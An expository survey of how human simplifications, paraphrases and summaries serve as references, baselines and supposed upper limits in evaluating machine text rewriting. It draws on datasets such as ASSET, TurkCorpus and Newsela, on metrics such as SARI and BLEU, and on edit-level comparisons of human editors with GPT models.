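# Human-written simplifications and paraphrases as reference points for evaluating machine rewriting

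## Human rewrites as reference, competitor and upper limit

In automatic text rewriting, a branch of natural language processing, a program takes a sentence or passage (the source) and returns a version that is easier to read, shorter or in different words. These tasks have no single correct answer, because two careful editors will usually rewrite the same sentence differently, and both can be right. Researchers therefore evaluate a program by comparing its output with rewrites collected from people.

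A human rewrite can serve as a reference, a competitor or an upper limit when evaluating machine rewriting. As a reference, it is a text that evaluators compare with the system's output, often by counting shared words, and it only has to be one acceptable answer among many. As a competitor, it is scored by raters alongside the output, and its score applies only to those particular writers and raters. As an upper limit, it represents the best quality that anyone expects a system to reach. This use claims that no better rewrite exists, and collecting the human text doesn't show that.

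### What a rewrite may change

*ASSET* (Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues, 2020) defines a simplification as a text that is easier to understand than its source but keeps the main idea and most of the meaning. Its intended readers include non-native speakers and people with aphasia, dyslexia or autism. Since only most of the meaning has to be kept, the writer may leave some content out. The writer may also add content. *Data-Driven Sentence Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that a simplifier can replace a term with an explanation, make clear what a pronoun refers to or add a connecting word, which can make the simplification longer than the source.

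A paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the meaning, but it need not be easier or shorter. For example, "predominantly" is a fair paraphrase of "chiefly" but a poor simplification. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives a common definition, under which paraphrases are two units of language, from phrases to whole documents, that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. The stricter logical definition requires each text to entail the other, so that whenever one is true, the other is too. According to *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022), automatically built collections of paraphrases do not meet that standard, and data-driven work requires only approximately the same meaning.

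In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) described a summary as a reduction of the source that selects or generalises what is important in it. She also argued that the right summary depends on its readers and purpose, and dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion. *Beyond Text Generation* (2022) follows the definition by Radev and colleagues, which adds that a summary is no longer than half of the source and usually much shorter.

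In practice, summarisation and simplification overlap, because shortening a text partly simplifies it. *Can summarization approximate simplification?* (2025) compared the output of BRIO, a summarisation system, with professional simplifications of news articles from the publisher Newsela, which come in four levels. When BRIO worked paragraph by paragraph, its summaries were closest to the level 1 versions, which are the least simplified, and the match got worse through levels 2 to 4.

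The differences are easiest to see in the following source sentence, which Alva-Manchego and colleagues print beside one human rewrite from each of three simplification corpora.

| Text | What the writers could do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Source | | He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching. |
| TurkCorpus | Replace difficult words, without deleting or splitting | He rooted in London, devoting himself mainly to practical teaching. |
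| HSplit | Split the sentence only | He settled in London. He devoted himself chiefly to practical teaching. |
| ASSET | Reword, split and delete as they saw fit | He lived in London. He was a teacher. |

The HSplit writer changed little apart from adding a full stop, and the result, one word longer than the source, is both a simplification and a paraphrase. The TurkCorpus writer swapped two words. "Mainly" is easier than "chiefly", but "rooted in London" is odd English and no easier than "settled". The ASSET writer changed the most, producing eight plain words that a beginner could read but that carry less information. In the source, a man moves to London and gives most of his working time to practical teaching; the ASSET version could also describe a lifelong Londoner who taught theory. The source more or less entails the rewrite, but the rewrite does not entail the source, so it is a simplification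 but not a strict paraphrase. It is also too long to be a summary under the half-length rule, which would allow at most five words, such as "He taught in London".

### The rewrite as reference

Evaluators use references largely to save money. Alva-Manchego and colleagues note in their survey that human ratings are the preferred evidence, but these are expensive and may require linguists or members of a particular audience, such as children with dyslexia. Once people have written references, a program can score any number of outputs against them at almost no cost. Researchers usually score simplifications with BLEU, which measures the word sequences an output shares with the references, and SARI, which also accounts for what the system changed in the source.

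An output's score depends heavily on which reference it is compared with. *MUSS* (Martin, Fan and colleagues, 2020) gives a machine version of the London sentence: "He settled in London and devoted himself to teaching." Most readers would accept it. Eight of its nine words also occur in the HSplit rewrite but only three in the ASSET rewrite, so it looks excellent against one and poor against the other. This is why researchers often collect several references for each source sentence, eight in TurkCorpus and ten in ASSET. In a set of that size, even the clumsy TurkCorpus sentence is useful, because it records that a writer may replace "chiefly" with "mainly".

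There is probably no single best human rewrite of a sentence. Alva-Manchego and colleagues drew one ASSET rewrite and one TurkCorpus rewrite at random for each of 359 sources and asked crowd workers to compare them. The workers found the ASSET text easier to read in 41.2% of comparisons and the TurkCorpus text easier in 20.1%. They thought the TurkCorpus text better expressed the original meaning in 37.9% of comparisons and the ASSET text did so in 23.7%. In the remaining cases they judged the two similar. People would therefore pick different references depending on whether they cared more about ease of reading or fidelity.

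"Human" references can also include text first drafted by a machine. For *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), experts edited simplifications drafted by a language model, and the edited versions became the references.

### The rewrite as competitor

When raters judge human rewrites in the same way as system outputs, the human texts' score is the human baseline. Raters usually judge whether a text is fluent (grammatical and natural), whether it preserves the meaning of the source (which many papers call adequacy), and whether it is simpler than the source. The three expert raters in *DETECT* (2025), a study of German simplification, still used these criteria.

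A Likert scale gives the rater a few steps, typically 1 to 5, and a continuous scale runs from 0 to 100. To rate simplicity, some researchers prefer a scale from −2 to +2, on which a rewrite as hard as its source gets 0 and a harder one gets a negative score. *Simple and Effective Text Simplification Using Semantic and Neural Methods* (2018) explains that this distinction is less clear on a scale from 1 to 5. Other researchers use no scale and ask raters which of two texts is better. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers on generating longer texts and found such pairwise comparisons in 22% of them, the same share as Likert scales.

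Inter-annotator agreement measures how much raters agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a common index, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An intraclass correlation serves a similar purpose for numerical ratings. Low agreement may mean that the question is a matter of taste or that the instructions were unclear, and Mei and colleagues warn that the index does not distinguish between the two. Only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement.

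*LENS* (Maddela, Dou and colleagues, 2022) took 60 long sentences from recent Wikipedia text, each with two human rewrites and the outputs of several systems, and collected ratings of the same texts in three ways. On 0–100 scales for fluency, meaning and simplicity, GPT-3.5, with five examples in its prompt, averaged 88.62, while the human rewrites averaged 88.53 and 88.30. GPT-3.5 led because it scored higher on meaning preservation, with 92.10 against 88.23 and 88.87. Raters found its text less simple than either human version, 81.17 against 84.50 and 83.91, although simplicity is the purpose of the task. On Likert scales the order of the averages was reversed, and on a single scale for overall quality the humans led by about two points. Agreement between raters was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.23 and 0.32 for the three methods. Given this low agreement, a lead of 0.09 that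 depends on weighting the three qualities equally is no evidence of better writing.

The baseline also depends on who the writers are. In an older set of 100 sentences, Maddela and colleagues obtained overall ratings for four human versions, from 86.69 for an ASSET rewrite down to 78.36 for sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, which a program had matched with the sources. MUSS, Martin and colleagues' simplification system, scored 84.48, below both ASSET rewrites and above the other two human versions. A paper could therefore truthfully report that MUSS beats people or that it does not, depending on which version it used for comparison. This is a good reason to describe the people behind a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for their number, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them.

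Researchers also use ratings to test the automatic scores. A rank correlation expresses how far a metric puts outputs in the same order as raters do. Maddela and colleagues take pairs of outputs, count those that the metric and the raters order alike (concordant) and those that they order oppositely (discordant), and compute

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant).

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when the metric does no better than chance. SARI reached 0.149 on the 60 recent sentences, so it scored the better of two rewrites higher about 57% of the time, even though all the raters agreed on the order of these pairs.

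### The rewrite as upper limit

It is natural to assume that no system can rewrite text better than people do, and that a human score is therefore the upper limit. To get a human score from an automatic metric, researchers hold out one human rewrite from the reference set and score it as if a system had written it. Martin and colleagues do this with each reference in turn and average the results. They also duplicate one of the remaining references at random, so that the human text and the system output are both scored against the same number of references, which is ten for ASSET. The duplicate adds no new wording, so the human text still has only nine different rewrites to match. Where a source has only two human rewrites, as in the recent dataset from Maddela and colleagues, one serves as the reference and the other is scored as if it were system output.

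A program can score higher than human rewrites, so the human score is not an upper limit. On ASSET, held-out human rewrites get a BLEU score of 68.95 out of 100, while a program that returns the source unchanged gets 92.81. Evaluators include this program, called the copy baseline, to expose measures that reward doing nothing. If copying outscores human simplifiers, the measure cannot be tracking simplicity. The likely cause is that writers keep many of the source's words even when they are free to change them, and with ten references for each source, most of its word sequences appear in at least one reference.

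Copying can also do well with human raters if the question is broad enough. In the older set from Maddela and colleagues, unchanged sources averaged 76.81 for overall quality, about a point and a half below the sentences from Simple English Wikipedia. Copying remains a problem with newer models. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. It found that the prompted models often scored higher on semantic similarity to the text but tended to copy their input. Human raters favoured the fine-tuned models overall.

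On TurkCorpus, the copy baseline scores 26.29 SARI, well below the held-out human rewrites at 40.04, as expected. MUSS scored 42.62, higher than the human rewrites, but this does not show that it writes better than people do. Martin and colleagues had tuned its settings, which control such things as the length of the output and how common its words are, to get the highest SARI on a separate set of sentences. The crowd workers who wrote TurkCorpus were trying to simplify sentences and had no score to aim for. Each of them also made choices that the others did not share, and a held-out rewrite can lose points for an unusual choice whether it is a blunder like "rooted" or a good phrase.

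MUSS did not exceed the held-out human SARI score on ASSET, where Martin and colleagues also asked volunteers to rate 50 outputs from each system from 0 to 4. The higher-rated version of MUSS scored higher than the human rewrites on simplicity (2.22 to 1.80) and lower on meaning preservation (3.12 to 3.44). The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

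## How human rewrites are collected and how instructions shape them

Human simplifications come mainly from encyclopedia articles that exist in both an ordinary and a simple edition, from professional editors, and from crowd workers paid to rewrite sentences. Both the collection method and the instructions affect what the rewrites look like.

### Simple Wikipedia and Newsela

Simple English Wikipedia is a separate edition of the encyclopedia, written in easier language for children and people learning English. Many of its articles have a counterpart in the ordinary edition, and a program can pair up sentences that seem to match. The Parallel Wikipedia Simplification corpus of 2010 contains about 108,000 such pairs and was for years the standard benchmark for simplification. It took little work to build, but the volunteers who wrote the simple articles had no detailed guidelines and very rarely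 rewrote an ordinary article from start to finish. Many of the paired sentences are therefore not rewrites of each other.

In *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research*, Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles (2015) read 200 randomly chosen sentence pairs and judged only half of them to be real simplifications. In 17%, the sentences had different meanings or only partly overlapped. In another 33%, the meaning matched but the "simple" sentence was no easier. In one such pair, about a man who collapsed while hunting, the two versions differ only in the format of the date and the spelling of "Strauss".

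Better alignment software can reduce mismatches. *Neural CRF Model for Sentence Alignment in Text Simplification* (2020) trained an alignment program on manually annotated sentence pairs. The program outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin and produced a new Wikipedia corpus, Wiki-Auto. However, an aligner cannot help when the volunteers did not make the sentence simpler.

Newsela's editors write four simplified versions of each article for schoolchildren at different grade levels. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,130 of these articles. The grade 12 version of one begins, "Slightly more fourth-graders nationwide are reading proficiently compared with a decade ago". The grade 3 version simplifies this to "Fourth-graders are better readers than 10 years ago." Across the corpus, the average sentence shrinks from 23 words to 12, and the simplest versions use about half as many different words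 as the originals. In the Wikipedia corpus, the vocabulary falls by only 18%, probably in large part because Newsela's editors write for a defined reader and work with a readability score.

Newsela's editors rewrite whole articles, so researchers who want sentence pairs still have to align them. Xu and colleagues measured how many words two sentences share, after reducing each word to its dictionary form:

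similarity = (number of words in both sentences) / (number of words in either sentence).

They discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.40, or below 0.20 if the editor had split the sentence. "But few of them can actually read well" and "But few of them read well" have six words in common out of eight, so their similarity is 0.75. In the ASSET rewrite of the London sentence, "He was a teacher" shares only "he" with the source and scores 1/13, or about 0.08, so this rule would discard it. Aligned corpora therefore tend to lose the most heavily rewritten sentences and can make editors look more cautious than they are. Newsela's licence also prevents researchers from publishing the data they trained and tested on.

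### The ASSET protocol

When crowd workers rewrite a given sentence, the source of each rewrite is known, and researchers can collect as many versions as they can afford. The main difficulty is finding workers who can and will do the job. The TurkCorpus paper reports only that the researchers checked each worker's first few submissions and removed workers who did badly.

Alva-Manchego and colleagues recruited workers for ASSET on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Before the main task, they screened for people who had more than 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 95%, and a home in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The residence requirement and the test that followed were meant to ensure good English.

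Applicants then took a qualification test that also served as training. They read explanations and examples of different kinds of change, then simplified three sentences. The researchers read every submission to exclude spammers and people who could not do the task. Of 100 applicants, 42 passed.

The instructions were the same for the test and the main task. They included examples of replacing and reordering words, splitting a sentence and deleting unimportant information, and one that combined all of these changes. The workers decided which changes to make to each sentence.

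In the main task, the 42 workers received sentences in batches of four. They submitted a confidence score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) with each rewrite. An earlier crowdsourcing project had proposed using such scores to find rewrites that needed checking. The source sentences were the 2,359 Wikipedia sentences already used for TurkCorpus. Each has ten rewrites, so the dataset contains 23,590 simplifications. Of the source sentences, 2,000 are for tuning systems and 359 are for testing them.

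More than half of the applicants failed ASSET's simplification test, so a system that matches the writers who passed may well write better than the average crowd worker. Unlike Newsela, ASSET does not assign grade levels to its rewrites. Its ten rewrites of a sentence may suit ten different readers, and the dataset does not record which reader each one suits.

### What the writers were allowed to do

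TurkCorpus, HSplit and ASSET contain rewrites of the same 359 test sentences, but only ASSET's workers were free to reword, split and delete. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018) used four annotators with native or near-native English to create HSplit for *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*. Alva-Manchego and colleagues measured the rewrites in all three datasets with the same software.

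| Share of rewrites that | TurkCorpus | HSplit | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| split the source sentence | 4.6% | 68.2% | 20.2% |
| have less than 75% of the source's characters | 9.9% | 0.1% | 31.2% |
| reorder at least one word | 19.4% | 10.1% | 28.3% |
| copy the source exactly | 16.3% | 26.5% | 0.4% |

Most of these figures follow from the instructions. HSplit's annotators could not cut anything, so almost none of their rewrites are much shorter than the source. The instructions also affected how many sentences were left unchanged. TurkCorpus workers had little to do when a sentence contained no difficult words, and Sulem and colleagues told their annotators to leave a sentence alone if splitting it would damage its grammar, fluency or meaning. ASSET's workers could nearly always find something to cut or reword, and they returned only about one sentence in 250 unchanged. The share of unchanged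 sentences, such as TurkCorpus's 16%, therefore doesn't show how many sentences people consider simple enough already. Some ASSET workers may also have felt that returning a sentence unchanged would look like doing no work.

The three datasets differ in their writers as well as their rules, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. HSplit gives some idea of how much the individual writer matters. Two of its annotators were told to split sentences as much as possible, and they split 68% and 86% of them. The other two were told to split only where this made the sentence simpler, and they split 63% and 71%. The number of splits depended more on the annotator than on which of these two instructions the annotator had. But even the annotator who split the fewest sentences split about three times as many as the ASSET workers and nearly fourteen times as many as the TurkCorpus workers. A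 rule that forbids or requires an operation therefore has a clear effect despite individual habits, while a small difference in emphasis may not.

These rates also limit what each dataset can test. TurkCorpus is poorly suited to testing whether a system splits sentences well, because its references contain few splits. A claim that people rarely split or delete when they simplify means little without the instructions they were given.

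### Adapting the protocol to Chinese

Chinese has no equivalent of Simple English Wikipedia, so two groups collected rewrites from scratch, changing the ASSET protocol. *A New Dataset and Empirical Study for Sentence Simplification in Chinese* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) presents CSS, which has two rewrites for each of 383 sentences. The researchers required writers to have a university degree, and five of ten candidates passed their test. The writers labelled each rewrite with the operations they had used. To catch careless work, the researchers mixed in check items for which they already had a good answer.

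They also paid bonuses for combining several operations in one sentence. Nearly half of the rewrites do so, but this partly reflects the bonus and should not count as evidence of how people simplify without one. Writers gave a confidence score of 1 when they had not simplified a sentence. Yang and colleagues checked these cases and removed sources that did not need simplifying, so CSS cannot test whether a system leaves such sentences unchanged.

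In CSS, 11.8% of rewrites split the sentence and 9.1% are under 75% of the source's length, compared with 20.2% and 31.2% in ASSET. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to the Chinese language. A long Chinese sentence often consists of short clauses in a row, with fewer nested clauses to separate, and many idioms allude to a story or a historical quotation, so explaining one takes more words than using it.

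In *MCTS*, Chong, Lu and colleagues (2023) addressed both points in their instructions. They replaced sentence splitting with "structure changing", which covers turning a complex sentence into a series of comma-separated clauses, or a double negative into a plain statement. They also widened paraphrasing to include explaining idioms. Their dataset has five rewrites for each of 723 sentences, mostly written by students of linguistics or computer science. Of the 73 people who registered, 35 passed a 20-sentence test, a pass rate close to those for ASSET and CSS.

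Chong and colleagues chose sources with difficult vocabulary and gave the writers a tool that showed how difficult each word was. The share of easy words rose from 39.6% in the sources to 45.9% in the rewrites, compared with a rise from 40.9% to 44.3% in CSS. They take the larger rise as a sign of deeper simplification, but it may be partly due to the tool, since writers who can see which words count as difficult will probably replace those first.

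### Whether the writers are still human

TurkCorpus, HSplit and ASSET all predate ChatGPT. Anyone who collects rewrites now has to account for workers who paste the source into a chatbot and submit the output.

Early evidence that crowd workers use ChatGPT came from summarisation, a task very close to simplification. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts, repeating part of an experiment from 2019. They trained a classifier to distinguish the human summaries from 2019 from summaries by ChatGPT, then applied it to 46 new ones. It gave 21 (46%) a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. But the classifier does not seem to produce many false positives,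 since at the stricter threshold it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and again estimated that about a third had used a language model. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, they tested ways to prevent this. Estimated use fell from 27.6% without any measures to 15.9% when they asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, which workers could not copy as text. Asking only for a summary "in your own words" made no significant difference.

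The suspected machine summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones did (40.1% versus 31.2%), but they were also much more alike. This is a serious problem for references, because ten workers using the same chatbot would probably give far fewer different answers than ten people writing on their own.

More recent estimates of AI use vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for repeated pasting and for participants who admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. The study covered survey answers rather than rewrites, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions. But every participant had an approval rate above 98%, compared with ASSET's threshold of 95%, so a good record on Mechanical Turk is no longer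 a reason to assume that a worker's text is human. A qualification test that asks workers to simplify three sentences would not help much either, because they could use a chatbot to complete it.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the estimate to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Other researchers combine several measures. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected judgments of online posts, banned AI, blocked known programs that can operate a web page for a worker, and flagged participants who copied text from the task.

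Machine text can remain in a dataset even when researchers notice it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen language-model responses in their data, and six of the 44 had kept such responses without marking them.

### References that begin as machine drafts

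*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, which appeared in July 2026, discloses that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini drafted the simplifications. The sources are expert summaries of research papers on language processing.

In the first phase, readers from scientific and technical fields outside computer science saw a source summary and its draft in random order. In 92 comparisons, they found the draft easier to understand 73 times and simpler 70 times. They found the draft more natural 36 times and the source more natural 14 times, and saw no difference in the other 42. They also marked the words and sentences they found difficult.

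In the second phase, computer science researchers and graduate students edited the drafts, with access to the sources and the readers' marks. The 47 summaries they completed, out of 92, became the references. Their guidelines stressed keeping technical terms where accuracy required them and preserving the strength of scientific claims. For example, an editor restored "computational lexicon" where GPT-4o-mini had written "computer-based dictionary".

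The readers' preferences show that the drafts were easier to read than unsimplified text, but not how GPT-4o-mini compares with a human simplifier, because the readers saw no human simplifications. The readers also did not rate the edited versions, which may be harder to read than the drafts. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a US school grade from word and sentence length, gives 13.0 for the edited versions and 12.1 for the drafts.

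A system output that closely matches one of these references resembles a text that an expert checked and accepted. This is useful evidence, particularly on terminology, which the editors deliberately corrected, but it is weak evidence that the system writes like a person. Editors have little reason to change a draft sentence that is merely acceptable, so some of the wording in the references probably comes from GPT-4o-mini. Models that produce similar wording would then score higher for choices that no human writer made, and GPT-4o-mini would benefit most. The size of this advantage is unknown, because the published scores compare the drafts and the edited versions with the sources but not with each other. One way to estimate it would be to have other experts simplify the same 47 summaries without seeing the drafts.

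## What people keep, change and drop when they simplify

TurkCorpus and ASSET contain simplifications of single sentences. A professional editor who simplifies a whole article can also drop a sentence, merge it with its neighbour or add a new one to explain it. Petersen and Ostendorf studied these choices in 2007 by comparing 104 English news articles with professionally simplified versions. According to Alva-Manchego and colleagues, the pair matched the sentences by hand and recorded whether the editor had dropped each one, split it, merged it with another or kept it as a single sentence. Sometimes the editor had both split a sentence and cut part of it.

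In 2011 Bott and Saggion compared 200 Spanish news articles with manual simplifications and found a longer list of operations. It includes changing difficult words, inserting phrases, reordering and "proximisation", which brings the text closer to the reader, for instance by adding a phrase about location or replacing the third person with the second. Bott, Saggion and Mille (2012), in *Text Simplification Tools for Spanish*, studied editors' changes to find out what a program must do to produce similar text. Štajner, Drndarević and Saggion, in *Corpus-based Sentence Deletion and Split Decisions for Spanish Text Simplification*, did the same for news simplified for people with cognitive disabilities.

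Medero and Ostendorf (2011), in *Identifying Targets for Syntactic Simplification*, counted changes in 1,988 pairs of matched sentences from news articles and from the full and elementary editions of Encyclopaedia Britannica. Editors split 25% of the sentences. The simplified version had fewer clauses than the source in 30% of pairs, more in 23% and the same number in 47%. In one pair that lost clauses, a named speaker's remark that "it's important to note that aviation is growing" became "Also, more planes are flying." In another pair, which gained a clause, the editor explained mass transportation by comparing planes with trains and buses.

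More than half of the split sentences gained clauses, but an extra clause isn't always an explanation. Splitting alone can add one, because a phrase such as "limiting supply" needs a subject and a full verb when it becomes its own sentence.

### Which sentences editors drop and which they explain

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Discourse Level Factors for Sentence Deletion in Text Simplification*, examined the sentences that Newsela's editors leave out. They matched 50 articles by hand with a version for middle school (grades 6 to 8) and one for elementary school (grades 3 to 5). They counted a sentence as dropped if no sentence in the simpler version shared any of its meaning. Editors dropped 17.2% of sentences for middle school and 44.8% for elementary school. Automatic matching gave only 27.2% for elementary school, which Zhong and colleagues attributed to false matches. Studies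 that rely on automatic matching therefore probably understate how much editors cut.

Whether editors drop a sentence depends partly on its role in the article. Zhong and colleagues used a program to arrange each article as a tree, with the main points near the top and supporting details further down. The dropped sentences were lower in the tree on average. Sentences that elaborated on another sentence were more likely to be dropped from the elementary version, and those that explained another were more likely to be kept in the middle-school version. Editors also dropped a smaller share of sentences from science articles and a larger share from long articles.

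Even with such clues, Zhong and colleagues could predict the editors' deletions only moderately well. Their best classifiers had F1 scores of 65.2 for elementary school and 59.7 for middle school, where 100 means finding every dropped sentence with no false alarms. Part of the shortfall comes from errors in their training data, which was matched automatically. The rest may arise because another editor might well have cut different sentences.

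Importance also affects what editors do within a sentence. Medero and Ostendorf found that, among the sentences editors changed, those closely related to the article's topic were more likely to gain clauses, and loosely related ones were more likely to lose them. An editor can cut a difficult aside but needs to explain a difficult idea that the article depends on.

Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, looked for explanations that Newsela's editors had added to their simplest versions. A program flagged 6,207 of 54,892 sentences because they matched nothing in the original article. Crowd workers checked 4,178 of these and confirmed 1,299 as explanations with new content. That is 2.4% of all sentences, and the true share must be higher because the workers didn't check a third of the flagged sentences. Even so, editors drop far more sentences than they add.

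Some of the explanations are definitions that would fit many articles, such as "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body," which an editor added to a story about Egyptian mummies. Others draw a conclusion from the story itself. In an article about a girl who attends two schools each year, the editor added "Switching between schools makes it more difficult to learn." Srikanth and Li studied how editors explain things but not when they choose to, which they consider the harder problem because it depends on what the writer believes readers already know.

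Cutting a sentence can also force changes elsewhere. *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of editing operations to design prompts, and the list includes repairing pronouns and other references. If an editor cuts the sentence that introduces a scientist, the editor has to replace a later "she" with the scientist's name.

### How SALSA records edits

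*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduced SALSA, a method for judging each edit separately, since counting changes doesn't show whether they helped. Annotators mark each edit as an insertion, deletion, substitution, reordering, sentence split or change of structure, such as turning a passive clause into an active one. They then record whether the edit leaves the sentence with less, the same, more or different information.

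Next, they assign the edit to one of 21 types. The table below lists 20 of them, and the other is a trivial change, which makes no real difference. Finally, they rate how much a successful edit helps or an error harms, from 1 (minor) to 3 (major).

| What the edit affects | Successful edits | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Elaboration, generalisation | Bad deletion, lost reference, repetition, contradiction, factual error, irrelevant addition |
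| Sentence structure | Reordering words, reordering phrases or clauses, splitting, changing structure | A failed attempt at any of these four |
| Wording | Paraphrase | More complex wording, rewording that changes the information, grammar error |

Elaboration adds helpful information, and generalisation removes information that is unnecessary or too complicated. Paraphrase here means a single edit that replaces words with simpler ones of the same meaning, which is a narrower sense than elsewhere.

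The ASSET rewrite of the London sentence is "He lived in London. He was a teacher." An annotator would mark a split and several deletions, including "chiefly" and "practical". Because these deletions remove information, they are generalisations if the kind of teaching is irrelevant to the main idea and bad deletions if it is relevant.

Heineman and colleagues collected about 19,000 edit annotations on 840 simplifications. Seven hundred of the simplifications are rewrites of 100 long Wikipedia sentences, with two human versions and five system outputs for each sentence. The five systems were MUSS, two sizes of Google's T5 model further trained on Wiki-Auto, and GPT-3.5 with and without examples in its prompt. The other 140 simplifications are outputs of seven systems, including GPT-4, for 20 more sentences. The annotators did not mark the human versions of those 20 sentences.

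The annotators were six undergraduates at a US university, all native English speakers, who had trained on more than 100 examples. Three marked the edits in each text, a fourth resolved their disagreements, and the first three then classified and rated the agreed edits. Before the disagreements were resolved, agreement on marking edits (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for deletions and 0.66 for splits, but only 0.12 for reordered words. The results for human writers are therefore more reliable on deletion than on word order, though they come from only two people.

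### Human and model edits in 2023

Errors made up 6% of the human edits and 16% of the edits across all the models. GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt (few-shot) had the lowest error rate of the five systems, at 9%.

Most of the models elaborated more and generalised less than the people did. GPT-3.5 tried to add content 17% more often than people did. Some of these additions were useful. One source text mentioned a candidate's defeat in 2019 and the winner's second term without naming the winner, and GPT-3.5 supplied the name, Klaus Iohannis. A human writer who didn't know Romanian politics would have had to look up the name.

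GPT-3.5 also made a greater number of successful edits than people did, but the people's edits were longer and more effective. People typically deleted, reworded or moved whole clauses, while GPT-3.5 often changed only a word or two, sometimes for no obvious reason, as when it changed "said on social media" to "reported on social media".

Heineman and colleagues also calculated an overall score for each simplification, based on the type, length and rating of every edit. Few-shot GPT-3.5 averaged 2.11 and the human versions 2.04, a negligible difference, especially since the human scores varied widely (standard deviation 2.16). People made fewer errors, but when the calculation covered only errors, weighted by length and severity, both scored 0.25. This is probably because people who cut too much tend to cut a whole phrase or clause.

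Heineman and colleagues published these figures in 2023, and current models are far more capable. GPT-4 already made fewer errors involving information than the other recent models they tested, but it still made some. For example, it turned a grocery inflation rate of 17.1% into a cost that "increased to a record 17.1%".

Cohen and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuned models simplified sentence structure more than prompted ones, but they did not compare the models with human editors. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) describes an automatic way to compare a model's edits with those in a human reference. A program identifies the inserted and deleted text, and a classifier labels each piece as an elaboration, a deletion or a change of wording. For changes of wording, the comparison covers only which source words the model and the person replaced, since a difficult expression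 may have several good replacements.

This approach needs no annotators and could easily be used to evaluate new models as they appear. But it measures whether a model makes the same choices as one editor, and a different choice may be just as good, since it is hard to predict which sentences editors drop.

### When dropping a detail is an error

Bad deletions made up 35% of the human errors but only 8% of few-shot GPT-3.5's errors, which suggests that people's typical mistake is cutting too much. Heineman and colleagues think many of these cases are matters of opinion. In one example, the source begins "Unlike the first film adaptation, in which director Samuel Fuller removed", and the writer cut "in which director". Some annotators called this a bad deletion and others accepted it. Heineman and colleagues think they disagreed because readers differ in how much they need a description of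 Fuller.

But the shortened version, "Unlike the first film adaptation, Samuel Fuller removed", has a more serious problem because it contrasts Fuller with the first adaptation, as though he had worked on a different film. In the source, he made the first adaptation. The shortened version is misleading even for a reader who knows who Fuller was.

The agreement figures are also evidence that bad deletions are not just a matter of taste. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement index similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for bad deletion, the highest of any error type, and 0.26 for more complex wording. Frequency may explain part of this gap, because bad deletion was also the most common error, and Heineman and colleagues found that agreement tended to be higher for common errors. Still, the annotators agreed about bad deletions more often than the Fuller example implies.

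Even if none of the bad deletions were real errors, people would still have a lower error rate than few-shot GPT-3.5. Their rate would fall from 6% to about 4% of edits, and the model's from 9% to about 8%.

Deletion can reasonably count as part of simplification. The definition of a simplification allows some loss of meaning, and Newsela's editors remove nearly half of an article's sentences when they rewrite it for young children. A child also learns more from finishing a shorter account than from giving up halfway through a complete one.

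People who need a simplification often can't check it against the source. A patient who can't follow a medical abstract won't notice that the simplified version leaves out a side effect. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) that readable medical information with factual errors is probably worse than none.

Under SALSA's guidelines, annotators judge a deletion by how relevant the missing information is to the sentence's main idea. One training example describes Booker T. Washington as an influential African American leader who was "born into slavery in 1856". Cutting that phrase counts as a successful generalisation, because the main idea is his leadership. In another example, removing the date two security flaws became public counts as an error of medium severity.

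Either judgement could reasonably be reversed for a different reader. A pupil studying the history of slavery needs to know how Washington's life began, and someone who only wants to know whether their computer is safe doesn't need the date.

The GPT-3.5 prompt asked for a text that non-native speakers could understand more easily. An adult learning English may know the subject well and need easier words rather than fewer facts. Native-speaking undergraduates can judge whether a detail matters to the sentence, but they may not know whether such a learner would need it. Anyone with the source can check whether the remaining text is still true, but they need to know who will read it and why to judge whether a missing detail matters.

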